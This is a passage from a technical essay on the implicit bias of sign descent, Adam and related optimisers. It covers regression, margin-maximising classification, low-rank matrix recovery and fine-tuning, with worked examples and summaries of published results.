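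Wang and Klabjan (2024), in *A Mirror Descent Perspective of Smoothed Sign Descent*, analyse this rule in a model that is linear in its inputs but not in its weights. Each regression coefficient is a difference of two squares, βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², and all the u and v start at a small positive number α. They assume that no feature is non-zero in more than one training example, so the problem separates into one-example problems. They then divide training into three stages:

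- **Warm-up.** In each pair, one of u and v pushes the coefficient in the wrong direction. It shrinks to a size of order ε by time 2α at the latest.
- **Sign descent.** The other member of each pair grows at nearly the same speed for all features.
- **Convergence.** Once the smallest gradient entry reaches ε, the steps begin to shrink, and the coefficients settle at an exact fit.

They prove that the endpoint approximately satisfies the optimality conditions for minimising a function close to the sum of |βⱼ|^(3/2). When each example has two features, they also explicitly bound the error in those conditions, and the bound falls as ε grows within a certain range. In their simulations with one example and two features, the endpoint moves towards the minimiser as ε grows.

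The approximation is loose, though, so the result gives some support for tuning ε but doesn't show where training ends. For the input (1, 2) with label 1, the bound is 0.299 when ε is close to zero, falls only to 0.298 at an ε of about 0.015, and then rises to more than 0.7 at the largest ε the theorem allows, about 0.045. With very small ε and α, u₁ and u₂ grow together and the coefficients end near (1/3, 1/3), whereas the fit with the smallest sum of |βⱼ|^(3/2) is (1/9, 4/9).

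We can also learn little from this analysis about the difficulty in ordinary linear regression. If no two examples share a feature, plain sign descent on the coefficients themselves has a simple endpoint, because each example's weights stay on their own line. The complications in this analysis come from the squares, which also change gradient descent's endpoint. From a small start, gradient descent ends near the sparse solution (0, 1/2) in this model instead of at (1/5, 2/5). *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends that result to any number of layers and to finite steps, relates the endpoint to a weighted l1 norm, and quantifies how the step sizes affect it. In such models, an experiment has to vary gradient descent's step size for the same reason as sign descent's.

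### Mini-batches and momentum

Averaging gradients before taking the sign gives a different result from averaging the signs. Karimireddy and colleagues use an example in which one gradient in four is 4 and the rest are −1. The average gradient is 1/4, so full-batch sign descent lowers the weight, but the average sign is −1/2, so sign descent with one example per step tends to raise it.

Single-example steps can make an exact fit impossible. Suppose all features are positive, as floor areas, ages and prices might be. Every input then has the sign vector (1, 1, …, 1), so each step moves all the weights by the same amount in the same direction. If the weights start at zero, they stay equal. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 1), both with label 1, weights all equal to b predict 6b and 4b, which can't both be 1. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version for losses with a unique minimum,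 showing that no choice of step sizes helps if all inputs have the same sign pattern, up to reversing every sign. The earlier formula Sᵀ(XSᵀ)⁻¹y also fails here, because XSᵀ has no inverse. In practice, the training loss stays high however small the steps become. Subtracting each feature's mean or using larger batches usually fixes this.

Step size also has to change with batch size. Xiao and colleagues show for one-pass training that the useful part of sign descent's movement grows roughly as the square root of the batch size, while the noise in each step stays the same. A batch four times as large therefore needs about twice the step size. Without this adjustment, noise may cause what looks like an effect of batch size.

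Karimireddy and colleagues trained neural networks on the image data set CIFAR-100 using sign descent, with steps scaled by the gradient's l1 norm. Its test accuracy was 2.2 percentage points below that of stochastic gradient descent with momentum at a batch size of 128, and 36 points below at a batch size of 8. Its training accuracy fell too, so the small-batch runs mainly show a failure to fit the data and don't show which exact fit the method reaches. They are therefore weak evidence against the earlier calculation, in which small batches help sign descent.

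Gradient descent stays in the row space with momentum, but sign descent oscillates more. In the one-example run with η = 0.01, a momentum of 0.9 carries the prediction past 1 to 1.65, and later swings reach about 0.2 above and below 1. With shrinking steps, momentum doesn't change the endpoint, because every averaged gradient is a multiple of the same input.

With several training examples, momentum can change which solution sign descent reaches. The averaged gradient lags by about β/(1 − β) steps, or nine steps for β = 0.9, so a weight keeps moving in the old direction after its gradient entry has changed sign. These extra steps can add to the null-space component. The lag is a fixed number of steps, so the distance covered during it shrinks with the step size. Running signum (sign descent with momentum) at several step sizes therefore shows how much of its difference from plain sign descent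 comes from the lag.

### Scaling and rotating the features

Changing a feature's units generally changes the solution each method reaches, so the experimenter should choose the scaling from the training data before the first run and use it for both methods.

Rotating the features can change the predictions of sign descent but not those of gradient descent. A rotation Q replaces each input x by Qx, and therefore X by XQᵀ. Gradient descent's minimum-norm solution w_mn becomes Qw_mn, so the prediction for a rotated new input is still (Qx)·(Qw_mn) = x·w_mn. Sign descent's predictions can change because rotating a gradient and then taking signs generally gives a different result from taking signs and then rotating.

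Even a small rotation of the input can greatly change the solution sign descent reaches. If we rotate the input (1, 2) onto the first axis, it becomes (2.236, 0). Sign descent then moves only the first weight and reaches the same solution as gradient descent. If we rotate the input by one more degree, to (2.236, 0.039), sign descent sets both weights to 0.44, while gradient descent sets the second weight to 0.008.

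In the random model, a rotation can greatly improve sign descent. With n = 100, p = 10,000 and a = 10, the relevant feature is one coordinate among 10,001, so sign(Xᵀy) is nearly orthogonal to it. A random rotation spreads the relevant signal over all the coordinates, adding about an/√p = 10 in magnitude to each entry of Xᵀy, as much as a typical chance correlation. The cosine of the angle between the sign vector and the relevant direction rises from 0.01 to 1/√π, or 0.56.

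| | Signal-to-noise ratio | Mean squared error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, before or after rotation | 10 | 0.25 |
| Sign descent, original features | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Sign descent, randomly rotated features | 6.8 | 0.26 |

These figures use the same approximations as before, with an error of about 9% in the last row. Sign descent's failure in this model therefore depends on a single feature holding the relevant information. After a rotation, we have to rotate the weights back before measuring the ratio of relevant to irrelevant weights.

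A useful additional test is to repeat both runs with randomly rotated input coordinates, rotate the learned weights back, and compare them with the original ones. For gradient descent, the two sets of weights should match up to rounding, which checks the code. For sign descent, any difference beyond the noise floor measures how much the result depends on the choice of coordinates.

DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) found the same sensitivity in a small classification network (*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*). On the original data, Adam and sign descent learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one. After a rotation of less than six degrees, they learned a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. Changing the coordinate axes to the eigenvectors of the average of ggᵀ restored the curved boundary. Here g is the gradient at randomly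 drawn weights.

In linear regression, this change of coordinates makes the two methods end at the same solution. Some of the new axes span the row space and the rest span the null space. Every gradient lies in the row space, so its entries along the null-space axes are zero, and sign descent starting from zero never moves along them. If it fits the data, it therefore ends at the minimum-norm solution, the same one gradient descent reaches.

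Gradient entries that should be exactly zero may come out as 10⁻¹⁷ on a computer, and the sign function turns each of them into a full step. The weights then drift through the null space because of rounding errors alone. If the result changes between single and double precision, this drift may be the cause. Setting gradient entries with magnitude below a small tolerance to zero prevents it.

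## Applying the result to Adam, classification and neural networks

In linear regression, training stops once the model fits the labels, so anything sign descent has added in the null space remains. Classifiers usually train with a loss that never reaches its minimum, so the weights keep growing and the early steps lose their influence. The l-infinity norm then describes sign descent's solution exactly.

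### Classification with logistic or exponential loss

Suppose every label y is 1 or −1 and the model predicts the sign of w·x. The margin of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The exponential loss e^(−margin) and the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) both fall as the margin grows but never reach zero. The data are separable if some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Doubling such a vector lowers the loss, so no finite weight vector minimises it. The weights therefore grow without bound, and only their direction affects the predicted classes.

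We can compare directions by dividing the smallest margin in the training set by the norm of the weights. The best direction depends on which norm we use. For the single input (1, 2) with label 1, the direction (1, 2) has the largest l2 margin and (1, 1) has the largest l-infinity margin.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough step size turns towards the direction with the largest l2 margin, wherever it starts. An example's influence on the gradient falls exponentially with its margin, so late gradients come almost entirely from the examples with the smallest margins. The weights grow like log t in the direction these examples determine, so the starting point and early updates make up a shrinking share of the weights.

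The starting weights (3, −1) fit the input (1, 2) with label 1 exactly, so in regression with squared loss, gradient descent would never move from them. Under exponential loss, it keeps adding positive multiples of (1, 2), and the ratio w₂/w₁ tends to 2, but extremely slowly. With infinitely small steps, the ratio is 0.81 at time 10⁶, 1.19 at time 10¹² and 1.86 at time 10¹⁰⁰. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the final direction typically shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t.

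In 2018 Gunasekar and colleagues extended the result to steepest descent in any norm. Their Theorem 5 states that, under exponential loss and with bounded step sizes, the method reaches the largest margin in its own norm, whatever the start. For sign flow, the argument takes only a few lines. Let γ be the largest l-infinity margin, and let u be a vector that attains it with no entry above 1 in absolute value. Moving along u raises every margin at a rate of at least γ, so it lowers the total loss L at a rate of at least γL. No movement with the same maximum speed per weight lowers the loss faster than sign flow, so after time t

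L ≤ L₀e^(−γt).

Every margin is at least −log L, and no weight has moved further than t. The smallest margin divided by the l-infinity norm is therefore at least

(γt − log L₀)/(t + ‖w₀‖∞),

which tends to γ. The starting weights w₀ and the initial loss L₀ are constants in this formula, so their influence fades as t grows.

AdaGrad is an exception. It scales each coordinate's step using the sum of that coordinate's past squared gradients, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove that these sums stay bounded on separable data. The first few gradients therefore affect the relative step sizes for the rest of training, and the final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

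Some of the regression results carry over to classification unchanged. If the labels are 1 or −1 and each entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y has the same sign as its label, the minimum-norm solution also points in the direction with the largest l2 margin. If the condition of Wilson and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 holds, sign(Xᵀy) has the largest l-infinity margin. The data set in their 2017 paper meets both conditions, so each method assigns new cases to the same classes under exponential loss as under squared loss.

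The result is similar in the random model with one relevant feature, where the largest l-infinity margin is roughly 700 or more for the values used before. The relevant feature can contribute only 10 of that margin, so the earlier lower bound of 44% on sign descent's error rate holds here too.

### Adam and its stability constant

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves the corresponding result for full-batch Adam without the stability constant ε. Adam reaches the largest l-infinity margin for a general class of step-size schedules, and does so in polynomial time for many of them. Wang and colleagues proved in 2022 that Adam with a fixed positive ε reaches the largest l2 margin, as gradient descent does.

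*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciles the two results by working out when each applies. As in regression, Adam changes from sign descent to gradient descent once the gradients fall below ε. By then a classifier's weights are already large, and the remaining steps change their direction very slowly.

The input (1, 2) shows how slowly this happens. Suppose the smoothed rule g/(|g| + ε), with ε = 10⁻⁸, is applied to the exponential loss in infinitely small steps from zero. After a total step length of about 6, the two weights have risen almost together to about (6.1, 6.2), and the gradient has shrunk to about the size of ε. Reaching a ratio w₂/w₁ of 1.5, halfway between the ratios for the two predicted directions, takes a total step length of about 7 × 10¹². With a constant step size of 0.001, the first stage takes about 6,000 steps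 and the second about 7 × 10¹⁵.

Fan and Szepesvári prove that this pattern holds for full-batch Adam on separable data, with step sizes that shrink like t^(−a) and a sufficiently small ε. For a between 1/3 and 1, the switch to gradient-like updates comes after on the order of log(1/ε)^(1/(1−a)) steps, when the classifier still has nearly the largest l-infinity margin. The number of steps needed to get close to the largest l2 margin grows as a power of 1/ε, or exponentially in a power of 1/ε if a = 1. With Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the l-infinity description is therefore more useful for training runs of realistic length. The later move toward the largest l2 margin can raise or lower accuracy on new data long after the training error has reached zero.

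A schedule that shrinks ε during training can produce directions between these two. *Stability Annealing Selects the Implicit Bias of Smoothed Sign Descent* (2026) proves for exponential loss that the rate of shrinking determines the direction. For the input (1, 2) and ε shrinking like e^(−κt), the weights approach the direction (1, 1) if κ is above 3, the largest l-infinity margin, because ε vanishes faster than the gradient. If κ is below 3, the ratio of the gradient to ε approaches a constant. For example, κ = 11/6 gives the direction (3, 4).

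### One example per step

Batch size can also change the direction. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam with one example per step reaches the largest l2 margin, while full-batch Adam reaches the largest l-infinity margin. This can happen when every feature is 1 or −1, because all entries of a single example's gradient then have the same absolute value. Adam's denominators are therefore equal for all weights, and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and a varying step size. On general data, the paper approximates Adam for β₂ close to 1 by a method that maximises the margin in a weighted l2 norm, with weights that depend on the data.

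By contrast, the same paper proves that sign descent with momentum reaches the largest l-infinity margin at any batch size. This result requires momentum. Suppose the inputs are (3, −1) and (−1, 3), both with label 1. Without momentum, single-example steps go along (1, −1) and then (−1, 1), so they cancel and the weights stay near zero. With a momentum parameter above about 1/3 and small steps, both entries of the averaged gradient keep the right sign, and the weights grow along (1, 1), as they do with full batches.

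### Neural networks since 2017

Wilson and colleagues supported their linear example with experiments on neural networks, tuning every optimiser equally. On the image data set CIFAR-10, the test error was 7.65% for stochastic gradient descent and 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. The adaptive methods improved faster at first but then levelled off. The results on text were closer. In a character-level model of *War and Peace*, stochastic gradient descent had the lowest test loss, with RMSProp just behind. On one parsing task, stochastic gradient descent scored 91.24 after 31 passes over the data, while Adam scored 91.11 after only 6. Wilson and colleagues recommended that practitioners reconsider using adaptive methods.

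Practitioners mostly kept using adaptive methods, and the main alternative to Adam for training large language models is now Muon rather than stochastic gradient descent. The evidence on images has also become more mixed, because newer experiments test networks on data that differ from the training data.

*The Rich and the Simple* reports one such experiment with handwritten digits. Images of the digit 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2, which formed the other class, had a green one. A two-layer network could therefore classify the training images by colour alone. On test images with the colours swapped, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent classified 66.6% correctly, and the one trained with Adam 86%. A network that relied only on the patch would have got every test image wrong, so both had learned something about the digits, but the one trained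 with Adam had learned more. Its predictions also matched those of a linear model trained on the same task less often, 84% of the time compared with 95.5% for the network trained with stochastic gradient descent.

The paper's theory explains the difference using data with two features. One class forms a single cluster, and the other forms two, one above and one below the horizontal axis. The horizontal position is the simple feature, since a straight vertical boundary separates the classes fairly well. The vertical position also helps, but only if the boundary bends. A neuron that responds to the second class and initially tilts slightly upwards gets slightly more gradient from the upper cluster than from the lower one, so its vertical gradient entry is positive but small. Gradient descent follows the much larger horizontal entry, and all its neurons end up along the horizontal axis. Sign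 descent turns the small entry into a full step, so the neurons that respond to the second class split between the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the network learns a bent boundary. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified linear loss, but the trained networks showed the same pattern without these assumptions.

Equalised growth helps here because the hard-to-learn feature is real. The same property made Adam memorise noise in the network of Zou and colleagues, where the small gradient entries were irrelevant. The digit experiment resembles the earlier calculation with a bright misleading pixel, where sign descent gives a strong feature a smaller share of the prediction than gradient descent does.

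Adam doesn't remove the dependence on misleading features. In another experiment, each image showed a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. In the worst group of test images, accuracy was 0.81% with stochastic gradient descent and 14.17% with Adam, both far below chance. After retraining only the last layer on balanced data, the figures rose to 71% and 85%, so Adam's network had learned more about the photographs than its original predictions showed. Adam also did better in the worst group on four standard benchmarks of this kind. According to the paper, a preference for simple features can still help when test data resemble the training data.

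### Recovering a low-rank matrix

In August 2026, Singh compared nine optimisers on the matrix task described earlier, in which a product UVᵀ of two weight matrices has to recover a low-rank matrix. The prediction depends only on the product, so rotating the columns of U and V in the same way doesn't change it. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo (which preconditions whole matrices) and a version of Adam with one shared denominator follow the same path after such a rotation. Adam, RMSProp, sign descent with momentum, Lion and Adafactor don't, because they rescale individual entries or take their signs.

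The two groups' relative errors did not overlap when each method used its best step size. The highest error in the first group was 0.313, and the lowest in the second was 0.337. Singh then changed how Adam shares its denominators.

| Denominators in Adam | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| One for each weight (ordinary Adam) | 0.570 | 14.5 |
| Shared within each row | 0.461 | 9.0 |
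| One for all weights | 0.201 | 5.4 |

Sharing step sizes within rows makes the path independent of the rotation but closes only about 30% of the gap in error, so most of the gap comes from the step sizes that remain unequal. Starting from small values, gradient descent grows each singular direction of the matrix at a rate proportional to that direction's current size, so it fits the strongest directions first and keeps the rank low. Adam's division enlarges the steps for weak entries, which weakens this ordering.

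The structure of the model matters as much as the optimiser. If we trained the 1,600 matrix entries directly on the 462 measurements, gradient descent would reach the minimum-norm solution, whose expected squared error is about 71% (1 − 462/1600) of the target's squared length. This is a relative error of 0.84, worse than Adam's 0.570 with the factored model.

The grouping has exceptions. Sign descent with momentum recovers the matrix almost perfectly if the step size decays for long enough. Muon does poorly at the step size that fits the data fastest, and Shampoo with a fixed damping constant does worse than Adam at four of five matrix sizes. The advantage of low rank also depends on the target. When Singh added a dense component to the rank-3 matrix, gradient descent overtook Muon once this component made up about 4% of the target's squared length. Adam had the largest error of the three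 throughout.

The same symmetry exists inside transformers, where an attention head uses two weight matrices only through their product. Singh trained pairs of networks that computed the same function at the start but had differently rotated weights. With stochastic gradient descent, both networks in a pair kept computing the same function, up to rounding error. With Adam, they differed from the first step, and by the end of training the relative distance between their products was 56%.

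### Adam with noisy labels

Label noise can lead Adam to sparser solutions than stochastic gradient descent, the opposite of what happens with sign descent in ordinary linear regression. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, study the difference-of-squares model described earlier, βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², with new random noise added to the labels at every step. The noise keeps the weights moving after the model fits the original labels, so they slowly drift through the set of exact fits.

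The drift depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Stochastic gradient descent lowers the sum of its diagonal entries, and Adam lowers the sum of their square roots. In this model with features of 1 or −1, the diagonal entries are 4uⱼ² and 4vⱼ². At the minimum of either sum, one of uⱼ and vⱼ is zero, so the two sums become

stochastic gradient descent: 4 Σ|βⱼ|
Adam: 2 Σ√|βⱼ|.

A single coefficient of 1 and a hundred coefficients of 0.01 have the same sum of absolute values, but their sums of square roots are 1 and 10, so Adam's rule favours the single coefficient.

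In an experiment with 10,000 coefficients, of which 50 were non-zero, Adam's test loss dropped sharply at about 420 training examples. The test loss of stochastic gradient descent fell more gradually as the number of examples grew. Adam's advantage depends on H being nearly diagonal. When the same authors trained products of matrices with label noise, Adam had a higher test error than stochastic gradient descent.

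This effect doesn't occur in ordinary linear regression, where H is XᵀX for every weight vector. All exact fits have the same sharpness, so the drift can't reduce it. The theory also assumes small step sizes and a β₂ very close to 1, so that Adam's denominators change slowly.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

The optimiser determines how fine-tuning changes a model's trained weights. Qu and colleagues pretrained two 561-million-parameter language models, one with Adam and one with Muon, and then fine-tuned each with both optimisers. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank addition. The table gives perplexity after fine-tuning divided by perplexity before, so lower is better.

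| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

Fine-tuning with a different optimiser from the one used in pretraining made the result worse, whether the switch was from Muon to Adam or from Adam to Muon. LoRA reduced this penalty by 39% for the Muon-pretrained model and 78% for the Adam-pretrained one. The pattern was similar for Llama 2-7B, a larger model pretrained with Adam. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, it solved 61.7% of the test problems with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, it solved about 59.6% with either optimiser.

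Qu and colleagues attribute the penalty to the different implicit biases of the two optimisers and illustrate these biases with the one-example theorem. They also found that models fine-tuned with the other optimiser needed smaller steps, which suggests that the switch damages what the model has learned. The linear theory supports only part of this explanation. It predicts that different optimisers change the same starting weights in different ways, but it does not explain why the optimiser used in pretraining should be better for fine-tuning.

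In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (November 2026), Li, Gai and colleagues tested whether pretraining with Muon or AdamW produces a better model to fine-tune. They pretrained models with 30 to 600 million parameters and ran about 29,000 fine-tuning experiments, judging each model by how well it learned the new task and how much of its earlier ability it kept. For a model with 60 million parameters, Muon gave the better trade-off after 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining, but AdamW did better with more data, even though Muon had the lower pretraining loss throughout.

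The reversal came earlier for larger models. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter in the smallest model and at 10 in the largest. The study only partly confirms the switching penalty. Models pretrained with AdamW consistently did better when fine-tuned with AdamW, but neither optimiser was consistently better for fine-tuning models pretrained with Muon.

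The proposed explanation is that the two optimisers differ in how well the model's answers withstand small changes. Li, Gai and colleagues measure this as the gap between the correct answer's score and the average wrong score, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. In their language models, this ratio was larger for Muon with little pretraining data and larger for AdamW with a lot. They prove a similar trend for a linear model that stores pairs of random vectors. After one step from zero, the ratio for gradient descent exceeds Muon's once there are enough pairs per dimension, and the advantage approaches 18%. The proof uses gradient descent in place of AdamW, so it covers the effect of Muon's equal singular values but not Adam's separate scaling of each weight.
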